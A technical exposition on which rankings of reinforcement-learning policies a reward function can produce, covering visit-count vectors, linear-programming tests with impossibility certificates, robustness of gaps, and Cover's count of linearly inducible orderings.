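We can classify three policies by computing their visit counts and subtracting one vector from the other two. If either difference is zero, or if the two differences are equal, at least two of the vectors coincide. Otherwise the vectors are collinear exactly when one difference is a multiple of the other. For $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{11}$ and "stay with probability ¾", subtracting $F(\pi_{00})$ gives $(-1.5, 0.5, -0.5, 1.5)$ and $(-0.75, 0.25, -0.25, 0.75)$, and the first is twice the second. Replacing "stay with probability ¾" with the uniformly random policy changes the second difference to $(-1, 0.5, 0, 0.5)$, which is not a multiple of the first. Longer lists of policies require linear programming.

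| Visit-count vectors | Strict orders (of 6) | All orderings (of 13) | What the designer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not collinear | 6 | 13 | Choose any order, and any three returns | Three deterministic policies with different visit counts |
| Collinear but distinct | 2 | 3 | Choose which outer policy is best; the middle one stays in the middle | $\pi_{00}$, "stay with probability ¾", $\pi_{11}$ at a discount factor of 0.5 |
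| Two coincide, the third differs | 0 | 3 | Put the third policy above or below the tied pair, or level with it | Two policies that differ only in states they never reach, and one that behaves differently from the start |
| All coincide | 0 | 1 | Nothing: all three tie under every reward function | Three policies that differ only in states they never reach |

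## Testing a longer list and computing a reward for it

For a list of any length, solving one linear programme (maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities) shows whether some reward function produces the wanted order. The calculation gives either a reward table that works or a set of weights proving that no table does.

### The linear programme

Write the wanted order from worst to best as $\pi_1 < \pi_2 < \dots < \pi_n$, where $<$ means "ranks below". The designer then takes four steps:

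1. Compute the visit counts. For each policy, solve the flow equations for the total visits $w(s)$ to each state, then set $F(s,a) = w(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$.
2. Subtract neighbours. For each $i$ from 1 to $n-1$, let $d_i = F(\pi_{i+1}) - F(\pi_i)$.
3. Solve the linear programme

$$\text{maximise } \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad R \cdot d_i \ge \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad -1 \le R(s,a) \le 1 \ \text{ for every } s, a.$$

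4. Look at the largest possible $\varepsilon$. If it is positive, the table $R$ that achieves it realises the order. If it is zero, no reward function does.

The unknowns are the $|S||A|$ rewards and $\varepsilon$, the smallest gap in return between neighbouring policies in the list. It is enough to compare neighbours, because the gap between two policies further apart is the sum of the gaps in between. The maximum $\varepsilon$ is never negative, because setting every reward to zero gives $\varepsilon = 0$.

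Bounding the rewards doesn't rule out any orders, because a table that realises an order still realises it after the designer scales it down to fit the bounds. Without bounds, doubling $R$ would double every gap, so the maximum would be infinite whenever it was positive.

Maximising the gap also avoids a technical problem. Linear programmes cannot handle strict inequalities, and if the designer requires only $R \cdot d_i \ge 0$, a table that gives the same reward for everything satisfies the constraints and leaves all the policies tied. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They infer rewards from the behaviour of several imperfect demonstrators, and a constant reward satisfies their basic constraints. They therefore choose the reward that maximises the gap in return between the average demonstrator and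 a poor baseline policy, and they can add required gaps between pairs of demonstrators as further linear constraints.

In the two-state environment, the table 0, 3, 2, 2 from the first section produces the order $\pi_{00} < \pi_{01} < \pi_{11} < \pi_{10}$. The returns are 1, 2, 4.5 and 5, so the gaps are 1, 2.5 and 0.5. Subtracting 1.5 from every reward and then dividing by 1.5 brings the table inside the bounds, where it can be compared with others. The smallest gap is then 1/3.

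The linear programme does better. Its solution is $-1$, 1, 1, 0.6, which gives returns of $-1$, $-0.4$, 1.4 and 2, and a smallest gap of 0.6. We can check by hand that no other table within the bounds beats this. Multiply the gap between $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{01}$ by 0.6, multiply the gap between $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{10}$ by 0.4, and add them:

$$0.6\,(-0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5,\ 1) + 0.4\,(0,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ -1.5) = (-0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0).$$

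With rewards between $-1$ and 1, the inner product of $R$ with this vector is at most $0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6$. A weighted average of the two gaps is therefore at most 0.6, so the smaller gap is also at most 0.6.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019), written in 2011 and posted unrevised in 2019, uses a different objective. It sorts demonstrators into ranks and looks for a reward that maximises the sum of the gaps between ranks. With one policy per rank, that sum is the difference between the top and the bottom, so two neighbours may end up tied. The method also lets some demonstrators fall on the wrong side of a boundary for a penalty, which is useful when the ranking is unreliable. For example, Castro and colleagues ranked taxi drivers in Hangzhou by the share of the day they drove without a passenger, which is only a rough measure of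 skill. But because the method tolerates violations, it does not determine whether the exact order is possible.

### Certificates of impossibility

Now take the order $\pi_{00} < \pi_{10} < \pi_{11} < \pi_{01}$. The largest possible $\varepsilon$ is zero, and the table shows why.

| Required comparison | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{10}$ above $\pi_{00}$ | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
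| $\pi_{11}$ above $\pi_{10}$ | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| $\pi_{01}$ above $\pi_{11}$ | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Twice the first gap, plus the second, plus three times the third is zero under every reward function, but this sum would be positive if all three gaps were positive. The weights 2, 1 and 3 are a certificate of impossibility, which is a set of non-negative weights, not all zero, that makes the weighted sum of the required gaps zero under every reward function. Anyone can check a certificate by multiplying and adding, without trusting the software that found it. It is worth using exact fractions for this check, because a numerical solver may report a zero as a tiny positive number.

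Rearranging the sum gives an equation that all four returns must satisfy:

$$3J(\pi_{01}) + J(\pi_{10}) = 2J(\pi_{00}) + 2J(\pi_{11}).$$

The table 0, 3, 2, 2 passes this test, since $3 \times 2 + 5 = 2 \times 1 + 2 \times 4.5 = 11$. The designer wanted $\pi_{01}$ to beat $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{10}$ to beat $\pi_{00}$, so the left side would have to be larger than the right.

A certificate exists whenever no reward function works. This is Gordan's theorem, a form of Farkas' lemma, according to which any unsolvable system of linear inequalities can be combined, with non-negative weights, into a plain contradiction. Ramdas and Peña (2014), in *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins*, state Gordan's theorem as a choice between two alternatives, exactly one of which holds. For policy orderings, the alternatives are:

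- some $R$ makes $R \cdot d_i$ positive for every $i$;
- some non-negative weights $p_i$, adding up to one, make $\sum_i p_i d_i$ the zero vector.

(Dividing 2, 1 and 3 by 6 makes them add up to one.)

The two cannot both hold, because the same weighted sum of gaps would have to be both positive and zero. To see that one of them must hold, note that the weighted averages of the vectors $d_i$ fill a solid shape with the $d_i$ at its corners. Let $z$ be the point of this shape nearest to the origin. If $z$ is the origin, the weights that produce it are a certificate.

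If $z$ is not the origin, the designer can use $z$ as the reward table, and every gap is then at least $z \cdot z > 0$. To see why, suppose that $z \cdot d_i < z \cdot z$ for some $i$. The squared distance from the origin to the point $z + t(d_i - z)$ changes at the rate $2z \cdot (d_i - z)$ at $t = 0$, which is negative. A small step from $z$ towards $d_i$ would then reach a point of the shape nearer to the origin than $z$, which is impossible because $z$ is the nearest. With only two policies, $z$ is the difference between their visit counts, the same table that ranked one of two policies first in the previous section.

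### When every order is available

Before choosing an order for $n$ policies, a designer may want to know whether each strict order has a reward function that produces it. This is true exactly when the policies' visit-count vectors are affinely independent, meaning that no vector is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding to one (negative weights allowed). For three policies, this means that the vectors don't all lie on one line.

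As with three policies, a reward function can produce any order if the policies' visit-count vectors are affinely independent. Such vectors are also linearly independent, so the equations $R \cdot F(\pi_i) = c_i$ have a solution for any returns $c_1, \dots, c_n$ the designer picks. Padrol and Philippe (2021), in *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations*, study sweeps like the one in the first section, but in higher dimensions, with a flat surface instead of a straight line. If the points are affinely independent, each possible order is produced by sweeping in some direction.

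For the other direction, suppose that the vectors are not affinely independent. There are then numbers $c_1, \dots, c_n$, not all zero but adding up to zero, with

$$c_1 F(\pi_1) + \dots + c_n F(\pi_n) = 0.$$

If we move the terms with negative coefficients to the other side and divide by the sum of the positive coefficients, each side becomes a weighted average of visit counts. Returns are linear in visit counts, so under every reward function, a weighted average of the returns of the policies with positive coefficients equals a weighted average of the returns of those with negative coefficients. No reward function can therefore rank all the policies in the first group above all those in the second. In the two-state environment, no reward function ranks both $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{10}$ above both $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$.

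The visit-count vectors of $n$ policies are affinely independent if subtracting one of them from all the others leaves $n-1$ linearly independent differences. In that case, the designer can skip the linear programme, choose any returns, and solve the equations for a reward that produces them. Visit counts lie in a flat space of at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions, so at most $|S|(|A|-1)+1$ of them can be affinely independent. This limit is 1,601 in an environment with 400 states and 5 actions, but only three in the two-state environment, where any list of four policies therefore has some impossible order. A list that fails the test still has some possible orders, which the linear programme can identify one at a time.

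### The size of the gap

Even when an order is possible, it can be a bad idea to rely on it. The previous section showed that no reward function can rank "stay with probability ¾" above both $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ at a discount factor of 0.5. If the probability is 0.74 instead, that order is possible, but only barely.

The designer wants one policy to rank above two others, whose relative order doesn't matter, so the linear programme has one constraint for each of the two required comparisons. The best table gives $-1$ for staying in a state and 1 for switching. Both $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ then earn $-1$, and "stay with probability 0.74" earns $-0.96$, a lead of 0.04. No table within the bounds gives a larger lead, because the average of the two difference vectors is $(-0.01, 0.01, 0.01, -0.01)$, and the absolute values of its entries add up to 0.04. The uniformly random policy earns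 0 under the same rewards, so it leads by 1, which is also its largest possible lead.

A lead of 0.04 is easily lost to errors in the rewards and hard to detect. An error of 0.02 in each reward can eliminate it, while eliminating a lead of 1 takes an error of 0.5 in each reward. The return of a single run has a standard deviation of about 1 for these policies. Separating "stay with probability 0.74" from $\pi_{00}$ by twice the standard error would therefore take about 5,000 runs of each policy, but separating the uniformly random policy from $\pi_{00}$ would take only about ten. A learning algorithm that works from sampled returns has the same difficulty and may in practice treat the policies as tied.

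Ramdas and Peña give the general rule that, if $R$ has length at most one, the largest achievable smallest gap equals the distance from the origin to the nearest weighted average of the vectors $d_i$. The rule also holds for rewards in $[-1, 1]$ if we measure distance by adding up the absolute values of the entries, as in the two hand checks above. When this gap is small, some weights come close to being a certificate. They also cite a result by Cheung and Cucker that, for difference vectors scaled to length one, the gap equals the size of the smallest change to the vectors that brings the problem to the borderline between possible and impossible.

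The size of a lead means little without the scale of the returns. With rewards in $[-1, 1]$, returns lie between $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. A lead of 0.04 is 1 per cent of that range at a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.5, and 0.02 per cent at 0.99.

### Estimated visit counts and uncertain transitions

Outside small examples, a designer often has to estimate visit counts from recorded runs. Kim and colleagues use the standard estimate, which adds up the discounted visits in each run and averages over runs. Their main tabular experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with hidden portals, some of them short cuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew one more portal than the one before and supplied 100 runs of 40 steps. The linear programme still found useful rewards from these data. Under the inferred reward, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best return by an average of 0.428 with one demonstrator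 and 0.002 with twenty. However, the experiment tested only whether the reward made the right policy best, which is easier than getting a whole ranking right. Stopping after 40 steps at a discount factor of 0.95 also leaves out about 13 per cent of the total discounted weight.

The size of the gap determines how much estimation error the designer can tolerate. Suppose the absolute errors in each estimated vector sum to at most $\eta$. With rewards in $[-1, 1]$, each return is then off by at most $\eta$ and each gap by at most $2\eta$. If the linear programme finds a gap above $2\eta$, the reward table realises the order. Otherwise, the order may or may not be possible, and the designer needs better estimates.

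Smaller gaps can be due entirely to noise. Suppose that a designer simulates $\pi_{01}$ a hundred times and 51 of the runs start in state 0. The estimated visit counts are then 1.02, 0, 0, 0.98 instead of 1, 0, 0, 1. Even if the other three vectors are exact, the four are now affinely independent, so every order appears possible. For the impossible order $\pi_{00} < \pi_{10} < \pi_{11} < \pi_{01}$, the linear programme returns a gap of about 0.007 and a reward table of roughly 0.33, 1, −1, −0.33. With the exact counts, this table makes $\pi_{01}$ tie with $\pi_{10}$ and fall below $\pi_{11}$. The absolute errors in the vector for $\pi_{01}$ add up to 0.04, so a gap of 0.007 is too small to show that the order is possible.

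The designer can avoid this by estimating the environment once and computing every policy's visit counts from that single model. If the model starts 51 per cent of runs in state 0, all four vectors satisfy its flow equations and still lie in a plane. The certificate still holds, with weights of about 2, 1.01 and 2.96. Errors that the policies share also tend to cancel, because the linear programme uses only the differences between vectors.

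*Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar advantage in the related problem of identifying a near-best policy in a given set from as few samples as possible. It shows that estimating only the differences between policies is almost enough in reinforcement learning. One can estimate the behaviour of a single reference policy, and then only how the others deviate from it.

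Even with a single model, a small change can invalidate some certificates. For the order $\pi_{10} < \pi_{11} < \pi_{00} <$ "stay with probability ¾", the weights 0, 1 and 2 prove that the order is impossible, but any increase in the probability of staying makes it possible. This fits a general result from *A data-independent distance to infeasibility for linear conic systems* (2018). For orderings, the result is that when certificates exist but each gives some gap zero weight, arbitrarily small changes can leave no certificate.

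Errors in the transition probabilities matter more the further ahead the agent looks. Suppose that, for every state and action, the errors in the probabilities of the next state add up to at most $\delta$. The agent makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ discounted moves in all, and each misdirected move can affect everything that comes after it. Working this through the flow equations, the errors in a policy's visit counts add up to at most

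$$\eta = \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This worst-case error is $2\delta$ at a discount factor of 0.5, $90\delta$ at 0.9 and $9{,}900\delta$ at 0.99. Real errors are usually smaller, but with long horizons the designer can trust a gap computed from an approximate model only if the gap is large.

If the designer can narrow the environment down to a few candidates with the same states and actions, Abel and colleagues suggest combining the inequalities from all of them into one linear programme. If its maximum is positive, the solution is a single reward table that works in every candidate. They also prove that such a table may not exist even when each candidate has a suitable table of its own. In their example, two environments swap the effects of the two actions, so rewarding a particular state encourages the desired action in one and discourages it in the other. The example depends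 on rewards that ignore the action. If rewards can also depend on the action, penalising every unwanted action works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that similar failures exist for rewards on states and actions.

### The algorithm of Abel and colleagues and its cost

Abel and colleagues were the first in this line of work to turn policy orderings into a linear programme. Their algorithm takes a fully specified environment (states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and start state) and an ordering of deterministic policies, written as a list of comparisons. The ordering may contain ties and leave some pairs uncompared. The algorithm returns a reward function that satisfies every comparison, or reports that none exists. The same calculation works for randomised policies, because it uses only each policy's visit counts.

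Their proof for orderings requires a fixed minimum gap between policies that should not tie, whereas the procedure above maximises the gap. If the rewards have no bounds, both methods give the same yes or no, because the designer can scale up any table that works until its gaps are large enough. But requiring a fixed gap does not show how fragile the order is. Their pseudocode for acceptable sets does maximise the gap, but it omits the bounds on the rewards that an implementation would need.

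The algorithm works only if rewards can be any real number. If every reward must be 0 or 1, Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ordering is possible is NP-hard, so no known method solves all cases in polynomial time. They show that a fast method would also solve a logic problem known to be hard, which is to make each of many variables true or false so that a list of conditions such as "x or y or z" all hold. Each variable gets two final states, "true" and "false", and an action that leads to either with equal chance. The ordering must rank this action strictly between one that always gives 0 and one that always gives 1, so exactly one of the two states must have reward 1. The condition "x or y or z" becomes an action that leads to the three matching "true" states with equal chance and must rank above the action that always gives 0.

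With unrestricted rewards, the running time is polynomial in $N$, the largest of the numbers of comparisons, states and actions. Abel and colleagues give roughly $N$ steps for computing the visit counts and $N^3$ for solving the linear programme. The first figure is too low for short lists, because each policy needs its own system of $|S|$ equations, but the total is still polynomial.

"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the length of the list, and a list of all deterministic policies has $|A|^{|S|}$ entries. Four states and three actions give 81 policies, which is easy to handle. Twenty states and two actions give 1,048,576, and the cube of that is about $10^{18}$. The designer would also have to rank those million policies before the algorithm could start. A proof that such a ranking is impossible can still be short. The difference vectors lie in a space of at most 20 dimensions, so by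 Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result in geometry, some certificate needs at most 21 of the million gaps.

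## Orderings of deterministic policies that no reward can produce, and how many remain

A warehouse robot can keep left or keep right in each of two aisles. Keeping to the same side in both is fine, but mixing sides causes collisions, so the designer wants the two consistent policies ranked above the two mixed ones. No reward function can produce this ranking, whatever the warehouse layout or discount factor.

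Let $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{01}$, $\pi_{10}$ and $\pi_{11}$ be any four deterministic policies that differ only in two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, where $\pi_{ij}$ takes action $i$ in $s_1$ and action $j$ in $s_2$. No reward function ranks both $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ strictly above both $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{10}$, or the reverse.

Four policies can be strictly ordered in 24 ways. Eight of these orders put a diagonal pair in the top two places (two choices of pair, times two orders for the top two places, times two for the bottom two), and no reward can produce any of the eight in any environment.

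### The same-action task

Abel and colleagues use a task of this kind to prove that there are orderings no reward function can produce. Their environment has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. They liken the task to XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns the task into "take the same action in both states".

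Their proof assumes that the two acceptable policies are both optimal, so each action is optimal in each state. Under a Markov reward, whether an action is optimal in one state cannot depend on which optimal action the agent takes in the other, so the two unacceptable policies must also be optimal.

This settles the case where the acceptable policies tie for first place, but a designer may not mind if one is better than the other. In their appendix, Abel and colleagues state that the task is still impossible in that case, for every transition rule and every discount factor. They give no proof, but one follows from policy improvement, the standard method of improving a policy by changing its action in one state at a time.

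### A proof by policy improvement

Start from a policy $\pi$ and pick an alternative action in some state $s$. Let $A(s)$ be the advantage of the alternative, which is what the agent gains by taking it once in $s$ and then going back to $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. If $\pi'$ takes the alternative action in several states, then

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{s} w'(s)\, A(s),$$

where the sum runs over the changed states and $w'(s)$ is the discounted number of visits that $\pi'$ makes to $s$.

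To see why, suppose an agent follows $\pi'$ for the first $t$ steps and $\pi$ from then on. Following $\pi'$ for one more step changes the return only if the agent is then in a state $s$ where the two policies differ, in which case it adds $\gamma^t A(s)$. As $t$ grows from zero, the return moves from $J(\pi)$ to $J(\pi')$, and the additions sum to the right-hand side.

Now take $\pi_{00}$ as the starting policy, and write $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the advantages of switching to action 1 in $s_1$ and in $s_2$:

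- $J(\pi_{10}) - J(\pi_{00}) = w_{10}(s_1)\,A_1$
- $J(\pi_{01}) - J(\pi_{00}) = w_{01}(s_2)\,A_2$
- $J(\pi_{11}) - J(\pi_{00}) = w_{11}(s_1)\,A_1 + w_{11}(s_2)\,A_2$

The visits are never negative. If each single change lowers the return, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both negative, so making both changes cannot raise the return.

Suppose some reward function ranked $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ strictly above the other two policies. Each single change to $\pi_{00}$ would lower its return, so $J(\pi_{11}) \le J(\pi_{00})$. The same argument starting from $\pi_{11}$ gives $J(\pi_{00}) \le J(\pi_{11})$, so the two returns are equal. Since $A_1$ and $A_2$ are negative, this is possible only if $\pi_{11}$ visits neither $s_1$ nor $s_2$. But then all four policies behave identically and tie, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument shows that no reward function can rank $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{10}$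 strictly above the other two.

In the two-state environment with the earlier penalty of −1 for every change of state, both advantages relative to $\pi_{01}$ are −1. Changing one action loses 0.5, because the new policy makes 0.5 discounted visits to the state where the action changed. Changing both actions loses 2, twice the sum of the separate losses, because $\pi_{10}$ returns to those states more often. Although the losses do not simply add, changing both actions must lower the return because both advantages are negative.

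The argument also applies to more than two states. Abel and colleagues mention a grid world in which the agent should always move in the same direction, so the acceptable policies are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down". If the agent starts in one fixed cell and never slips, ties already rule this task out, because policies that differ only in unvisited cells have equal value.

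Starting some runs in every cell removes those ties, but the task remains impossible. If the four policies ranked above all others, changing "always left" to move right in any single cell would lower its return. Moving right would then have a negative advantage under "always left" in every cell, so "always right" would rank strictly below "always left". The same argument with the directions swapped would rank "always left" strictly below "always right", which is a contradiction.

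### The quadrilateral behind the rule

The flow equations give a second proof. The four policies agree outside $s_1$ and $s_2$, so at most $|S|+2$ of their visit counts can be nonzero. These counts must satisfy the $|S|$ flow equations, which leaves only two dimensions. The four vectors of visit counts therefore lie in a plane, however large the environment is.

If the vectors are distinct, they are the corners of a convex quadrilateral. Each side joins two policies that differ in one state, because randomising in that state moves along the side. The diagonals therefore join $\pi_{00}$ to $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{01}$ to $\pi_{10}$. Where they cross, some coin-flip mixture of $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ has the same visit counts as some mixture of $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{10}$. The two mixtures earn the same under every reward function, which proves that each of the eight forbidden orders is impossible.

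Ortner, in *Linear Dependence of Stationary Distributions in Ergodic Markov Decision Processes*, had already worked out these weights for a different objective, the average reward per step in the long run. The environments there are ergodic, meaning that under every policy the agent can get from any state to any other. Let $x_i$, $y_i$ and $z_i$ be the shares of time that $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{10}$ spend in state $s_i$, and write $V$ for the average reward. Ortner's formula for the behaviour of $\pi_{11}$ can be rearranged into

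$$y_1 z_2\, V_{00} + D\, V_{11} = x_2 y_1\, V_{10} + x_1 z_2\, V_{01}, \qquad D = x_2 y_1 + x_1 z_2 - y_1 z_2.$$

All four weights are positive, and the two on the left have the same sum as the two on the right. The weight $D$ is positive because $\pi_{11}$ spends a share $x_2 y_1 z_1 / D$ of its time in $s_1$. If the policies visit both states, the same equation holds for discounted returns, with discounted visits in place of shares of time. In the two-state environment at $\gamma = 0.5$, it becomes $J(\pi_{00}) + J(\pi_{11}) = 0.5\,J(\pi_{10}) + 1.5\,J(\pi_{01})$, which is the previous section's equation divided by 2.

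Ortner's Proposition 7 also covers some orderings with ties. If $\pi_{00}$ is strictly better than both $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{10}$, then $\pi_{11}$ must be strictly worse than at least one of them. The same holds for the other corners, and with "better" and "worse" swapped.

### Combining two policies that differ in many states

Ortner extends the rule to two policies that differ in any number of states. In each state, a combined policy takes the same action as one of the two original policies. If some combined policy is worse than both originals, another combined policy is better than both (Theorem 9 in the paper).

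The proof changes one policy into the other one state at a time, always making the best available change. If no combined policy beats either original, the two-state rule implies that the average reward never rises at any step. The same is true when changing the second policy into the first, so the originals are equally good. An induction then shows that all the combined policies are equally good too.

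This argument shows only that some combined policy beats the weaker of the two originals, and the stronger claim is false. Take the two-state environment, but let each action succeed with probability 0.9 and lead to the other state with probability 0.1. Set $R(0,0) = 0$, $R(0,1) = -3$, $R(1,0) = 0$ and $R(1,1) = 2$.

| Policy | Share of time in state 0 | Share of time in state 1 | Average reward |
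|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{00}$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $\pi_{01}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $\pi_{10}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| $\pi_{11}$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The combined policy $\pi_{10}$ is worse than both $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$, but the only other combination, $\pi_{01}$, earns 1 and does not beat $\pi_{11}$.

The weaker version is still enough for Ortner's main application, that any combination of optimal policies is optimal. Two optimal policies earn the same, so a combination that earned more than either of them would exceed the optimum, which is impossible.

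This result about optimal policies requires ergodicity. Ortner gives an example with two states and two actions. One action keeps the agent where it is and gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 0 and leads to either state with equal probability. An agent that chooses to stay in at least one state ends up staying in such a state forever, so its long-run average reward is 1. Three of the four policies are therefore optimal, but the fourth, which always takes the other action, averages 0.

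The eight strict orders are impossible even without ergodicity. A policy's long-run average reward is the limit of $(1-\gamma)J$ as the discount factor approaches 1. If one diagonal pair were strictly better than the other in long-run average reward, it would also be strictly better at some discount factor just below 1, which the policy-improvement proof rules out.

### Twelve orders out of 24

Excluding eight orders leaves 16, but a single environment never allows all of them. Skalse and colleagues computed the possible orders in the two-state environment at $\gamma = 0.5$ and found 12. The visit counts explain why. For any discount factor, adding them up entry by entry gives

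$$F(\pi_{00}) + F(\pi_{11}) = (1+\gamma)\,F(\pi_{01}) + (1-\gamma)\,F(\pi_{10}).$$

The returns satisfy the same equation. Measure them relative to $\pi_{01}$, writing $a = J(\pi_{00}) - J(\pi_{01})$ and $b = J(\pi_{11}) - J(\pi_{01})$. Then

$$J(\pi_{10}) - J(\pi_{01}) = \frac{a+b}{1-\gamma}.$$

The designer can choose $a$ and $b$ freely, because three deterministic policies with different visit counts are never collinear. These values determine the return of $\pi_{10}$. Suppose $a > b$, so that $\pi_{00}$ ranks above $\pi_{11}$. If $a$ is positive, we can scale the rewards so that $a = 1$, then lower $b$ to get each possible order in turn. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the orders are as follows.

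| Value of $a$ | Range of $b$ | Order, best to worst | Still possible at $\gamma = 0$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | $\pi_{10}$, $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{01}$ | yes |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0 | $\pi_{10}$, $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{01}$, $\pi_{11}$ | no |
| 1 | −1 to −0.5 | $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{10}$, $\pi_{01}$, $\pi_{11}$ | yes |
| 1 | −2 to −1 | $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{01}$, $\pi_{10}$, $\pi_{11}$ | yes |
| 1 | below −2 | $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{01}$, $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{10}$ | no |
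| negative | below $a$ | $\pi_{01}$, $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{10}$ | yes |

Exchanging $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ gives another six, which makes 12.

Each order borders two others, and exactly one pair of policies ties at each border. From any of the 12 orders, a designer can therefore tie only two of the six pairs, one at a time, without changing the other strict comparisons. In the third row, for example, $\pi_{00}$ can tie with $\pi_{10}$, or $\pi_{10}$ with $\pi_{01}$, but tying $\pi_{01}$ with $\pi_{11}$ would change other comparisons. If three policies tie, the fourth must tie too, as Skalse and colleagues also found.

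The four orders that this environment rules out beyond the universal eight include $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{10}$, $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{01}$ from best to worst. Rearranging the equation for the returns shows the conflict:

$$\bigl(J(\pi_{00}) - J(\pi_{10})\bigr) + \bigl(J(\pi_{11}) - J(\pi_{01})\bigr) = \gamma\,\bigl(J(\pi_{01}) - J(\pi_{10})\bigr).$$

In this order the left side is positive and the right side is negative or zero. But the order becomes possible if action 0 leads to state 1 and action 1 leads to state 0, because this relabeling swaps $\pi_{00}$ with $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{01}$ with $\pi_{10}$. It makes the other three possible too, so only the eight orders with a diagonal pair on top are impossible everywhere.

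At a discount factor of 0, only eight orders remain in the two-state environment. Only the first reward counts, so the choice in one state doesn't affect the value of the choice in the other. The equation becomes $J(\pi_{00}) + J(\pi_{11}) = J(\pi_{01}) + J(\pi_{10})$. In the table, the ranges of $b$ between $-\gamma$ and 0 and below $-1/\gamma$ disappear.

The order changes whenever the sweeping line from the first section becomes parallel to the segment between two of the points. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the four points form a kite whose six segments all have different directions, so the order changes 12 times in a full turn, which gives 12 orders. At $\gamma = 0$ they form a parallelogram, whose opposite sides are parallel, so the segments have only four directions and there are eight orders. In any environment where the four policies have different visit counts, they allow eight, ten or 12 strict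 orders, depending on how many pairs of opposite sides are parallel.

### Counting the orders of a longer list

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted the orders of any number of points in any number of dimensions. Cover's illustration is an art judge who scores each of $n$ paintings on $d$ attributes and ranks them by a weighted sum. For policies, the attributes are the coordinates of the visit-count vector, and the weights come from the reward. If $Q(n,d)$ is the number of strict orders of $n$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions, then

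$$Q(n+1,\,d) = Q(n,d) + n\,Q(n,\,d-1),$$

with $Q(2,d) = 2$ in every dimension and $Q(n,1) = 2$ for any list on a line. "General position" means that the points have no special alignments, such as three on a line or four in a plane.

The proof counts regions in the space of possible weights. For each pair of points, the weights under which the two tie form a hyperplane through the origin. These hyperplanes divide the space into regions, each corresponding to one order. Adding a point to a list of $n$ adds $n$ hyperplanes, one for its tie with each existing point.

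A new wall has $d-1$ dimensions, and the old walls cut it into $Q(n,d-1)$ pieces, the number of orders of $n$ points in $d-1$ dimensions. Each piece splits an old region in two, so the wall adds $Q(n,d-1)$ regions. Two new walls never cross inside an old region, because if the new point ties with both point $i$ and point $k$, then $i$ and $k$ also tie, which happens only on an old wall.

| Points | $d=1$ | $d=2$ | $d=3$ | $d=4$ | All strict orders |
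|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 172 | 480 | 720 |
| 8 | 2 | 56 | 646 | 3,976 | 40,320 |

In the plane, the formula gives $n(n-1)$, two orders for every pair of points. When $d$ is at least $n-1$, all $n!$ orders are possible, which agrees with the earlier result for affinely independent visit counts.

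All arrangements of the points in general position allow the same number of orders, but which orders are possible depends on the arrangement. Cover compares the four corners of a quadrilateral with a triangle that has a fourth point inside. Both arrangements allow 12 orders. Any corner of the quadrilateral can come first, but the point inside the triangle can never come first or last.

In the two-state environment, the four deterministic policies form the quadrilateral. If we replace $\pi_{01}$ with the uniformly random policy, that policy's point falls inside the triangle formed by the other three. The possible orders are exactly the 12 that put the random policy second or third.

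### Why the count is an upper bound

Cover defines points as being in general position if no $k$-dimensional flat, with $k$ less than $d$, contains $k+2$ of them. This condition is slightly too weak for the theorem. A parallelogram meets it, since no three corners lie on a line, but the corners have only eight orders instead of 12. The gap is in the induction step, which projects the old points along the direction from the new point to one of them and assumes that their projections are still in general position. Projecting a parallelogram along one side sends both ends of the opposite side to the same point.

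Kamiya, Takemura and Tokushige (2010), in *Application of Arrangement Theory to Unfolding Models*, use a stricter condition that closes this gap. They study judges who rank objects by distance, but the condition applies to any set of points. It requires that any $d$ segments that join pairs of points and form no closed loop have linearly independent directions. In the plane, this means no two segments are parallel.

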